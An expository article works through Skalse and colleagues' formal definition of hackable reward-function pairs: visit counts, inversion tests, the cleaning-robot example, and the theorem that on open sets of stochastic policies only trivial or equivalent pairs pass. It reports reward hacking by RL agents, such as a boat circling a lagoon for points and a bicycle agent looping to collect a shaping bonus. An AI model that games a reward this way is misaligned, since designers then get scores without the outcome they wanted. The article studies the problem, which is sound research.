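# Hackable and unhackable reward functions: the formal definition, how to test a pair, and what the test is worth

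## What must be fixed before two reward functions can be compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts step by step and learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the agent can take in each situation, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. The *true reward* is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants. Designers often cannot write it down in full, so they train the agent on a substitute, called the *proxy reward*. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces behaviour that scores badly on the true reward.

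OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited case in which the company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

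Here the true reward is a fast finish, which DeepMind (2020) describes as the intended goal, and the proxy is the game score. Circling earns a higher score than racing, but the designers prefer racing. Any step in training that replaced racing with circling would therefore raise the proxy and lower the true reward, even if the agent had not found the highest possible score.

Before training starts, a designer would like to know whether improving on a proxy reward could ever make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a yes-or-no question about a pair of reward functions. They call the pair hackable if the two functions rank some two ways of behaving in strictly opposite order. They assumed nothing about the path that training takes between behaviours, because optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly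 understood and its results are often random and suboptimal. The question is therefore mathematical, and answering it requires a precise account of what "ways of behaving" are and how a reward function ranks them.

### Environments, policies and returns

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in one of a set of states and takes one of a set of actions. It then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A starting distribution gives the probability of each first state. A discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t. The reward function R assigns a number R(s,a) to taking action a in state s. Some reward functions also depend on the next state, but averaging over the possible next states puts them in the same form.

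The *environment* is everything in this list except the reward function. This definition is narrower than the one in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where rewards also come from the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which restates the set-up of Skalse and colleagues, also uses the narrow sense. Defining the environment this way lets us change the reward function while keeping everything else fixed.

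Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states, finitely many actions (at least two), and no unreachable states. They allow γ = 1, but the 2026 restatement requires γ < 1. Every calculation in this section uses γ < 1, which guarantees that the infinite sums below are finite.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1, and stochastic in general. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies but infinitely many stochastic ones.

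Policies of this kind are *stationary*, meaning that the agent's choice depends only on the present state. A *non-stationary* policy may also use the history. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway where an agent can go left or right. An agent that picks a direction at random once and sticks with it must remember its choice, so its policy is non-stationary. If it instead picks at random again at every step, its policy is stationary, and it will mostly move back and forth near the middle.

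The *return* of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

J(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward function orders policies by their return, with ties allowed. The comparison of two reward functions uses only these policy orderings, so the size of the returns does not matter. Doubling every reward doubles every return, and adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every return, but neither changes the ordering.

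### Return as a sum over visits

As defined, the return is an average over infinitely many possible histories. There is a more convenient way to keep the accounts, which is to record how often the agent does each thing. The *visit count* of a state-action pair is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes that action in that state:

F(s,a) = Σₜ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t)

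Many papers call these numbers the occupancy measure. Some, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), multiply them by 1−γ so that they sum to 1. Without that factor, they sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) for every policy.

The link to the return takes three lines. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

J(π) = Σₜ γ^t · (expected reward at time t).

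The expected reward at time t is the reward of each pair, weighted by the probability of that pair at that time:

J(π) = Σₜ γ^t Σ₍s,a₎ P(s and a at time t) · R(s,a).

Now change the order of the two sums and take R(s,a), which does not depend on t, outside the inner one. What remains inside is the visit count:

J(π) = Σ₍s,a₎ R(s,a) · F(s,a).

Milosevic and Scherf (2025) give this proof for the scaled version in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*. Changing the order is valid because the discounted sum converges.

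The formula puts the policy and the environment in F and the designer's wishes in R, which the original definition mixed together. It also makes the return linear in the visit counts, so if one policy's visit counts are halfway between those of two others, its return is halfway between theirs under every reward function. Skalse and colleagues use this linearity to derive how rarely a pair passes.

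Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that in a finite environment with γ below 1, every policy with memory has the same visit counts as some stationary policy. The two policies therefore have the same return under every reward function. In state s, the stationary policy takes action a with probability F(s,a) divided by the total visit count of s. The two policies can still produce quite different histories. In the paper's one-state example, a policy that always stops after a fixed number of steps has the same visit counts as one that stops at random.

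### A two-state environment

Skalse and colleagues use an environment small enough to work through by hand. It has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. From either state, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1. The agent starts in each state with probability 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.5.

There are four deterministic policies, written πij, where i is the action taken in state 0 and j is the action taken in state 1. Under π00, the agent is in each state with probability 0.5 at time 0, which adds 0.5 to each of the pairs (0,0) and (1,0). From time 1 onwards it stays in state 0 and takes action 0, which adds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 to the pair (0,0). The visit counts for π00 are therefore 1.5 for (0,0), 0.5 for (1,0) and zero for the other pairs.

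The policy π10 makes the agent switch state at every step. If the agent starts in state 0, it is in state 0 at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a discounted total of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and in state 1 at the odd times, for a total of 2/3. Starting in state 1 swaps the two totals. The average over the two starts is 1 for each state. The same method gives the totals for the other two policies.

| Policy | Behaviour | F(0,0) | F(0,1) | F(1,0) | F(1,1) |
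|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | go to state 0 and stay | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| π01 | stay in the starting state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| π10 | switch state at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| π11 | go to state 1 and stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each row sums to 2, which is 1/(1−0.5).

Each return can be calculated from the table in one line. Consider a reward function from the same paper with R(0,0) = 0, R(0,1) = 3, R(1,0) = 2 and R(1,1) = 1. The return of π00 is 1.5·0 + 0.5·2 = 1, that of π01 is 1·0 + 1·1 = 1, that of π10 is 1·3 + 1·2 = 5, and that of π11 is 0.5·3 + 1.5·1 = 3. The ordering is therefore π00 = π01 < π11 < π10. Summing the discounted rewards step by step gives the same return for π10. Starting in state 0 gives rewards of 3, 2, 3, 2, … and a discounted total of 16/3, while starting in state 1 gives 2, 3, 2, 3, … and a total of 14/3, so the average is 5.

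### The four policies lie in a plane

Each policy has four visit counts, so it is a point in four-dimensional space. The points cannot lie just anywhere in it, because an agent can only leave a state that it has entered. The total visit count of a state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the visit counts of all the pairs that lead into it, each weighted by the probability that it does. Milosevic and Scherf derive these conditions, the Bellman flow equations, for any finite environment. In the two-state environment there are two of them:

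F(0,0) + F(0,1) = 0.5 + 0.5·[F(0,0) + F(1,0)]

F(1,0) + F(1,1) = 0.5 + 0.5·[F(0,1) + F(1,1)]

Two equations in four unknowns leave two numbers free, so all the points lie in a plane. A convenient way to draw it is to take π00 as the origin and measure along the directions to π01 and π10:

- from π00 to π01: (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 1)
- from π00 to π10: (−1.5, 1, 0.5, 0)

In these coordinates, π00 is at (0, 0), π01 is at (1, 0) and π10 is at (0, 1). Going from π00 to π11 changes the counts by (−1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5), which is 1.5 times the first direction plus 0.5 times the second, so π11 is at (1.5, 0.5). The coordinate x is the visit count F(1,1) and y is F(0,1), as the fourth and second entries of the two directions show.

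The four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the stochastic policies fill it. In general, the visit counts of all policies form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' visit counts, which is the set of all their weighted averages (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*). This set lies in a space of |S|(|A|−1) dimensions, here 2·(2−1) = 2.

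However, averaging action probabilities differs from averaging visit counts. Averaging the action probabilities of π00 and π11 gives the policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state. Its visit counts are 0.5 for every state-action pair, so it lies at (0.5, 0.5), while the midpoint between π00 and π11 is (0.75, 0.25). An agent can reach the midpoint by choosing its first action with a coin toss and repeating that action forever, but this requires memory. The recipe of Laroche and colleagues gives a stationary policy that reaches the same point by staying with probability 3/4 and switching with probability 1/4 in either state.

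On this plane every reward function reduces to three numbers. The return of a policy at (x, y) is

J = J(π00) + x·[R(1,1) − 0.5·R(0,0) − 0.5·R(1,0)] + y·[R(0,1) − 1.5·R(0,0) + 0.5·R(1,0)].

For the reward function above, J = 1 + 0·x + 4·y. The constant 1 is the same for every policy, so only the slopes, 0 and 4, determine how the policies are ordered.

The returns depend on only three numbers derived from the reward function's four entries, so some changes to the entries leave every return unchanged. One such change adds −0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 to the rewards of the four pairs, in the order of the table. This turns the reward function from (0, 3, 2, 1) into (−0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 1.5), but the four returns are still 1, 1, 5 and 3. The change is an example of potential shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ to each state, here 1 to state 0 and −1 to state 1, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present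 state) to each reward. Along any history the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the first state, which averages to zero over the two starts. DeepMind describes the blocks in the boat race as a shaping reward too, but shaping that does not come from a potential can change which policy is best.

### What a test takes as input

Two different-looking reward tables can thus order all policies identically, and comparing them entry by entry would miss this. One table can also order the same policies differently in different environments. Suppose the rewards stay at (0, 3, 2, 1) and only the discount factor varies. The return of π00 is always 1, since the agent collects 2 at the first step in half of all starts and nothing afterwards. The return of π01 is 0.5/(1−γ), because the agent collects 1 forever in half of all starts. The two tie at γ = 0.5, but π01 has the lower return at γ = 0, where it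 gets 0.5, and the higher return at γ = 0.9, where it gets 5. A test therefore needs a fixed environment, including the discount factor.

The comparison also needs a *policy set*, the policies on which the two rewards must agree. In the boat race, ruling out every policy that enters the lagoon would have removed the reversal that OpenAI observed, though perhaps not every other reversal. In the two-state environment, the set might be the four corners of the quadrilateral or the whole quadrilateral, and a pair of rewards can pass the test on the corners but fail it on the whole. The true reward function and the proxy each give a definite ordering of the policies only once the environment and the policy set are fixed.

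## Testing a pair of rewards against the definition

Fix an environment and a policy set Π, and write J₁ and J₂ for the returns under two reward functions R₁ and R₂. Skalse and colleagues define R₁ and R₂ as *hackable* relative to Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If Π contains no such policies, R₁ and R₂ are *unhackable*. Two policies form an *inversion* if switching from one to the other raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. In the boat race, racing and circling are an inversion. A single inversion in Π makes the pair of rewards hackable, however small the differences in return.

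Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first presented the same definition in a workshop paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, using the words "gameable" and "ungameable". They noted that some writers use "reward hacking" for a wider category that also includes reward tampering, where the agent corrupts the process that produces its rewards. For the main conference later that year, they switched to "hackable" and "unhackable", though the listing in the proceedings still has "Reward Gaming" in its title.

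### Why the definition covers every pair of policies

A designer mostly cares about the policy that training will deliver, but it is hard to predict which one that will be, and a better optimiser may later find something quite different. It therefore makes sense to compare even policies that training might never visit. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, in which better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that outscored earlier ones by so much that it broke the simulator. They also cite training curves that would have led a designer who saw only the early part of the run to trust the proxy, because the true return first climbs along with the proxy return and then collapses while the proxy return keeps rising.

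The definition covers every pair of policies, so the path training takes between two policies does not matter. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and an engineer saves an early policy and a late policy from a training run. If the late policy has the higher proxy return, its true return is at least as high as the early one's, even if there were dips or restarts in between. But if the two policies have the same proxy return, the late one may have the lower true return.

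*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes this kind of safety as ordinal and global. It is ordinal because only the ranking of the policies counts, and global because the ranking has to hold across the whole policy set.

### Symmetry, ties and chains

Exchanging the names π and π′ in the definition has the same effect as exchanging R₁ and R₂, so it makes no difference which reward is the proxy. This symmetry is odd, since only the proxy drives training, and Skalse and colleagues regard it as a weakness. Considering only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises would not remove it, because the two policies in any inversion already form such a sequence when the one with the lower proxy return comes first.

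Both inequalities are strict, so two rewards can differ without being hackable wherever one of them has a tie. A single condition expresses this:

[J₁(π) − J₁(π′)] · [J₂(π) − J₂(π′)] ≥ 0 for all π and π′ in Π.

The product is negative exactly when the two policies form an inversion, and zero when either reward gives them equal returns. A proxy can therefore tie two policies whose true returns differ, or separate two policies whose true returns are equal, without creating an inversion.

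Mathematicians already called functions that satisfy this condition *comonotonic*. Qoyyimi and Zitikis (2014), in *Measuring the lack of monotonicity in functions*, credit the definition to a 1986 paper by Schmeidler and mention its wide use in economics and insurance. *Comonotonicity and Choquet integrals of Hermitian operators and their applications* (2016) gives the product form and notes that the relation is not transitive, so f may be comonotonic with g, and g with h, without f being comonotonic with h.

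Two rewards can each be unhackable with a third reward but hackable with each other. The simplest example uses a constant reward as the third. A constant reward is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return. One factor of every product is then zero, so a trivial reward is unhackable with any other reward. Any hackable pair R₁ and R₂ is therefore an example, because each is unhackable with the constant reward.

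Two rewards also pass if they are *equivalent*, meaning they put the policies in the same order, ties included. Neither kind of pass is much use to a designer, because a trivial proxy gives training nothing to improve, and to write an equivalent one the designer must already have captured the whole true ordering. It therefore matters whether any other pairs pass.

Many pairs of ordinary functions of a number have no inversions, even though neither function is constant and the two order numbers differently. One such pair is ReLU, a function common in neural networks, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. ReLU is 0 for negative x and equal to x otherwise, while tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. Neither function ever falls as x grows, so no two values of x can form an inversion. Their orders differ because ReLU is 0 at both −2 and −1, while tanh rises from about −0.96 to about −0.76. ReLU gives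 the same value to some numbers that tanh ranks differently, but it never reverses tanh's order. A designer would like a proxy reward to relate to the true reward in the same way.

Small policy sets allow such pairs as well. Three policies a, b and c have 13 possible orderings: six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three tied. All 13 can occur, for instance if each policy pulls a different one of three levers. Skalse and colleagues draw the orderings as a graph, with a line between any two that are unhackable. Without the all-tied ordering, 18 of the 66 pairs of different orderings are unhackable. For example, a < b < c is unhackable with a = b < c and with a < b = c.

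Two different orderings without ties always fail the test, whatever the size of the policy set. They must rank some pair of policies differently, and without ties any such difference is an inversion. Two rewards that are not equivalent can therefore be unhackable only if at least one of them gives two policies the same return. Returns are linear in the visit counts, so their ties are much more restricted than those of arbitrary functions.

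### Checking a finite list of policies

We can apply the definition directly to a finite list of policies by calculating both returns for each policy, then checking the pairs of policies for an inversion. A list of n policies has n(n−1)/2 pairs.

A quicker test is to sort the policies by J₁ + J₂, from lowest to highest. The pair of rewards passes if neither return falls from one policy to the next. This test is based on a lemma in *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2023) that functions are comonotonic exactly when each is a nondecreasing function of their sum.

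To see why, suppose that J₁ falls at some step. The list is sorted by the sum, so the sum does not fall and J₂ must have risen. The two neighbouring policies are then an inversion, so the check also locates the failure. The same reasoning applies if J₂ falls. If neither return falls at any step, then neither falls between any two policies on the list, and there is no inversion.

### The cleaning robot

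Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot decides once which rooms to clean, so there are 2³ = 8 deterministic policies, one for each possible choice of rooms. A reward function gives each room a non-negative value, and the return is the total value of the rooms cleaned.

The table gives the returns of all eight policies under the five reward functions in the example. The numbers in brackets are the values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

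| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

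Suppose first that the owner values all rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but asks only for the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. Sorting by the sum of the two returns gives this order: none; kitchen; attic; bedroom; attic and kitchen; bedroom and kitchen; attic and bedroom; all three. In that order, the true returns are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and the proxy returns are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. Neither return falls at any step, so the pair passes the test.

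The pair passes the test and is neither trivial nor equivalent. The proxy creates a tie between cleaning the kitchen and cleaning nothing, and it breaks the true reward's tie between cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic.

Now suppose the owner asks only for the attic, so the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning the attic alone has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. These two policies form the only inversion among the 28 pairs of policies, but one is enough to make the two reward functions hackable.

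The other two cases use the proxy [1, 1, 1], which counts rooms, for an owner who values the rooms differently. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the pair is unhackable. The true returns are 1, 1.5 and 2 for cleaning one room, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 for cleaning two, and 4.5 for cleaning all three, so cleaning more rooms always gives a higher true return. The proxy ties policies that clean the same number of rooms, but it never reverses the true order of two policies.

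If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], the pair fails. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom has a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen alone has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 3. Again, this is the only inversion. The pair starts to fail when the kitchen's value rises above 2.5, the combined value of the other two rooms. At exactly 2.5, the two policies have the same true return, and the pair still passes.

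These verdicts cover the eight deterministic policies only, and both passes turn into failures if the robot may choose its rooms at random.

### Leaving out terms and ignoring fine detail

The passing examples simplify the true reward by leaving out a term or by ignoring small differences between terms. The failing examples use the same two methods, so neither is safe in itself. Whether a pair passes depends on how the values of the rooms add up.

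The first case is omission, where the proxy keeps the true values of some rooms and sets the others to zero. Let D be the total true value of the omitted rooms. In the worst case, the policy with the lower proxy return cleans all the omitted rooms and the other policy cleans none of them, which shifts the true comparison by D. So the pair passes exactly when D is no larger than the smallest gap between two different proxy returns. For [1, 1, 0], D and the gap are both 1, so the pair only just passes. For [1, 0, 0], the gap is 1 but D is 2, so the pair fails.

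Skalse and colleagues offer a looser guide: omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any one thing kept. Comparing the omitted rooms with each kept room is not enough. Suppose the true reward is [2, 1.5, 1] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and the proxy omits the kitchen, which is worth less than either of the other rooms. Cleaning the attic has a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2, but cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 1.5 and a true return of 2.5. The pair fails because the kitchen is worth more than the 0.5 difference between the attic and the bedroom. Keeping more rooms in the proxy, with the same rooms left out, does not help, since extra rooms add new proxy totals and the smallest gap between totals can only stay the same or shrink.

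Ignoring fine detail has a similar problem. With three rooms and a proxy that counts them, the pair passes exactly when the most valuable room is worth no more than the other two combined. This rule does not extend to larger houses. If five rooms have true values 1, 1, 1, 1.6 and 1.6, no room is worth more than any two others, but the two best rooms are worth 3.2 together and the other three are worth 3. The pair fails because the proxy ranks the three rooms above the two, reversing the true reward's ranking.

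Unhackability is also not transitive, so a series of changes that each pass the test can still produce a hackable proxy. Going from [1, 1, 1] to [1, 1, 0] passes. Going from [1, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0] passes as well, because under [1, 1, 0] every policy that cleans the attic has a return of at least 1, and every policy that does not has a return of at most 1. But the pair [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] fails. A designer who drops one term at a time therefore needs to check each version against the true reward, not just against the previous version.

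For a house with any number of rooms, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms that the rewards rank in strictly opposite order. This does little more than restate the definition in terms of rooms, but they found no simpler rule. A room that both policies clean adds the same amount to both policies' totals, so only sets with no room in common need to be compared. The empty set can also be left out because, with non-negative values, it never scores higher than another set. Together, these exclusions reduce the number of comparisons from 28 to 6 for three rooms, and from 523,776 to 28,501 for ten.

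### How this differs from having a good optimum

A more familiar requirement is that the best policy under the proxy is also the best under the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a proxy *misspecified* if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the truly optimal policy. The robot example shows that neither requirement implies the other.

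The proxy [1, 1, 1] and the true reward [1, 1.5, 3] form a hackable pair, even though cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both. Training that reached this policy would do no harm, but if training moved from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic and bedroom, and stopped there, the owner would be worse off than before.

In the other direction, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with the true reward [1, 1, 1], but one of its two optimal policies cleans only the attic and the bedroom, for a true return of 2 when 3 is available. This can happen only when policies tie for the highest proxy return. If an unhackable proxy has a single best policy, that policy must also be optimal under the true reward, because any policy with a higher true return would have a lower proxy return, and the two would form an inversion.

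Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use "hackable" in another sense, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that this policy produces. They call such a proxy hackable if its optimal policy achieves less true reward than the base policy. By that standard, [1, 1, 1] is not hackable for an owner with the true reward [1, 1.5, 3], whatever the base policy, because the proxy's optimal policy is to clean everything, and no policy achieves more true reward than that.

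The definition of Skalse and colleagues can be almost as narrow when the policy set is small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a method that corrects a proxy by asking people whether they prefer behaviour from the policy trained on the current proxy or from a fixed reference policy. They prove, under assumptions that include error-free preferences, that once the optimal policy for the corrected proxy stops changing, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. Its proxy return is also at least as high, because it is optimal for that proxy. The corrected proxy and the true reward are therefore unhackable on the set of just these two policies. This use of the definition is correct, but it compares only two policies and gives no assurance about the others that training passes through on the way.

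Even on a large policy set, the test checks only how the rewards order the policies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that we can know that a pair is hackable without knowing whether the resulting policy is beneficial or detrimental, let alone catastrophic. They suggest comparing the policy with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. In the failing example with [1, 1.5, 3], a robot that switches from the kitchen to the attic and bedroom lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5, still well above the 0 of a house with no robot. Conversely, a constant proxy passes the test with every true reward, although a robot trained on it might clean nothing.

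## Why almost no pair passes when policies may be random

The proxy [1, 1, 0] never reverses a ranking of the true reward [1, 1, 1] over the eight deterministic cleaning policies. If the robot instead tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, its expected proxy return and expected true return are both 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable once random policies are allowed.

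The other passing pair also fails when policies may be random. With the proxy [1, 1, 1] and the true reward [1, 1.5, 2], cleaning the attic for certain has a return of 1 under both. Cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.9 has a lower proxy return, 0.9, but a higher true return, 1.8.

Both failures start from a tie. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives the same return for cleaning the kitchen as for doing nothing, while the true reward gives one point more for cleaning the kitchen. A small chance of cleaning the attic breaks the proxy's tie but adds less true return than cleaning the kitchen. Deterministic policies don't allow such a small change, because a room is either cleaned or not. Random policies do, so two rewards that never conflict over them must match on both which outcome is better and by how much.

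Skalse and colleagues give an example where the two rewards look even more alike. An agent in a hallway can move left, move right or stay, and its reward depends on its position. The true reward is a bell curve over the positions, and the proxy is a step function. Under the bell curve, an agent at one position gets a higher average reward by moving to either of two other positions with equal probability than by staying, but under the step function it gets a lower one.

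Such conflicts can be found starting from any policy that leaves room to raise and lower the cleaning probabilities. If the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5, its proxy return is 1 and its true return is 1.5. Raising the attic's probability to 0.55 and lowering the kitchen's to 0.4 increases the proxy return to 1.05 but reduces the true return to 1.45.

### The theorem

To state the general result, we must define what it means for a policy set to have room to move in every direction. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so a stationary policy has |A|−1 free probabilities per state and |S|(|A|−1) in total. In the two-state environment, these are p, the probability of action 1 in state 0, and q, the probability of action 1 in state 1. The policies fill a square, with the four deterministic ones at its corners. A set of policies is *open* if, for each policy in the set,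 it also contains every policy close enough to that one. The inside of the square is open. The four corners contain no open set, and neither does a curve drawn across the square.

Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that in any environment, if a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. Corollary 1 applies this to the set of all stationary policies, which contains an open set because the policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set. The theorem also covers many smaller sets, including the near-optimal and the near-deterministic policies, but not finite sets of policies.

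The paper's abstract shortens this result to the claim that two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one is constant. This omits equivalent rewards, so taken literally it would make any non-constant true reward hackable with itself. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats the short version as an "if and only if" and concludes that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy. A proxy that doubles every true reward is a counterexample, because it ranks all policies the same way the true reward does.

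Constant reward functions are also only some of the trivial ones. In the two-state environment, the reward function (−0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5) has four different entries but gives every policy a return of 0.

### A short proof for policies with memory

The result is easiest to prove when the agent may remember its past. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of all non-stationary policies. In their proof, Skalse and colleagues compare every policy with mixtures of the best and worst policies.

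Some policy is best under both rewards, namely any policy with the highest J₂ among those with the highest J₁. A policy with a higher J₂ would have a lower J₁, and the two would form an inversion. By the same argument, some policy is worst under both.

Let m(λ) be the policy that tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and from then on follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. Its return under either reward is λ times the best policy's return plus (1−λ) times the worst policy's. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest.

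For any policy π, exactly one mixture m(α) has the same J₁ as π, and exactly one mixture m(β) has the same J₂. If α and β differ, let δ be halfway between them. When α is smaller than β, m(δ) has a higher J₁ than π and a lower J₂. When α is larger, m(δ) has a lower J₁ than π and a higher J₂. Either way, π and m(δ) form an inversion, so α must equal β.

The value of α therefore determines a policy's return under both R₁ and R₂. A policy with α = 0.3 is three tenths of the way from the worst return to the best under both reward functions, and the two orderings of policies are identical.

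In the robot example, the best policy under both rewards cleans everything and the worst cleans nothing. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 out of 3, so α = 1/3, but a proxy return of 0 out of 2, so β = 0. The midpoint is δ = 1/6. Cleaning the whole house with probability 1/6, and nothing otherwise, has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 1/3. This policy is worse than cleaning only the kitchen under the true reward but better under the proxy.

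### Why stationary policies need more work

A stationary policy cannot carry out m(λ), because it has no memory of the coin flip. Mixing the action probabilities instead breaks the proof, because the return need not rise steadily from one policy to the other. For example, with the reward function (0, 3, 2, 1) in the two-state environment, an agent that takes action 1 with the same probability p in both states has a return of 1 + 4p(1.5 − p). The return is 1 at p = 0 (π00), rises to 3.25 at p = 0.75, and falls to 3 at p = 1 (π11).

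The argument can be repaired for the set of all stationary policies. Laroche and colleagues proved that when γ is below 1, every policy with memory has the same visit counts as some stationary policy. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) credits Borkar with discovering this result for discounted problems, and gives a version for processes that eventually stop. Allowing memory therefore adds no new combinations of returns, so two rewards that are unhackable over all stationary policies are also unhackable over all policies with memory. The short proof then applies, and Corollary 1 follows.

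The repair does not prove Theorem 1, because a smaller policy set may contain neither the mixtures m(λ) nor any stationary policies with the same visit counts. If an engineer cares only about policies close to the one now running, the short proof's inversion would lie somewhere between the best and the worst of these policies, perhaps at a policy outside the set. The full proof therefore has to locate the inversion inside a small region, which requires knowing what that region looks like in terms of visit counts.

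### From policies to visit counts

The return is linear in the visit counts but not in the action probabilities. The full proof therefore moves from policies to visit counts, and it uses three facts to show that an open set of policies does not map to a set of lower dimension.

*Different policies have different visit counts.* Dividing F(s,a) by the total visit count of state s recovers the policy, provided that total is positive. Every policy in an open set takes each action with positive probability, since a probability of 0 could not be lowered. All states are reachable, so such a policy visits all of them and every total is positive. The division can fail for other policies. For example, if the agent always started in state 0 and stayed there, its visit counts would be the same whatever it would do in state 1.

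*Visit counts have no more free dimensions than policies.* Here the proof uses potential shaping, the change from the two-state example that gives each state a potential Φ. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way to give an agent extra guidance without changing which policies are optimal. Over a whole history, the added rewards sum to

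[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, the negative of the starting state's average potential. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that the policy does not affect the starting state, so the ordering of policies stays the same.

In one well-known failure of shaping, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced several known bugs of this sort to bonuses that do not come from a potential function.

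Skalse and colleagues use shaping to count dimensions. Shaping assigns a potential to each of the |S| states. If the potentials must average zero over the starting distribution, |S|−1 of them remain free, and no choice of them changes any policy's return. The reward table has |S||A| entries, so this gives |S|−1 independent directions in reward space that are orthogonal to every policy's vector of visit counts. The visit-count vectors therefore span at most |S||A| − (|S|−1) = |S|(|A|−1) + 1 dimensions. The entries of each vector also sum to 1/(1−γ), which confines the vectors to a flat slice of this space that misses the origin. The slice has one dimension fewer, |S|(|A|−1), which is also the number of free action probabilities. For the two-state environment the count is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which matches the plane drawn earlier.

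*An open set of policies fills a region with volume.* This follows from Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem (1912). If a continuous map sends an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space, and no two points land in the same place, then the image is open too. For example, we cannot continuously squash a disc into a curve without making some of its points coincide. The equal dimensions matter because a map can place a line in a plane without making any points coincide, and the line has no area. Visit counts vary continuously with the policy, and the two previous facts establish the theorem's other conditions.

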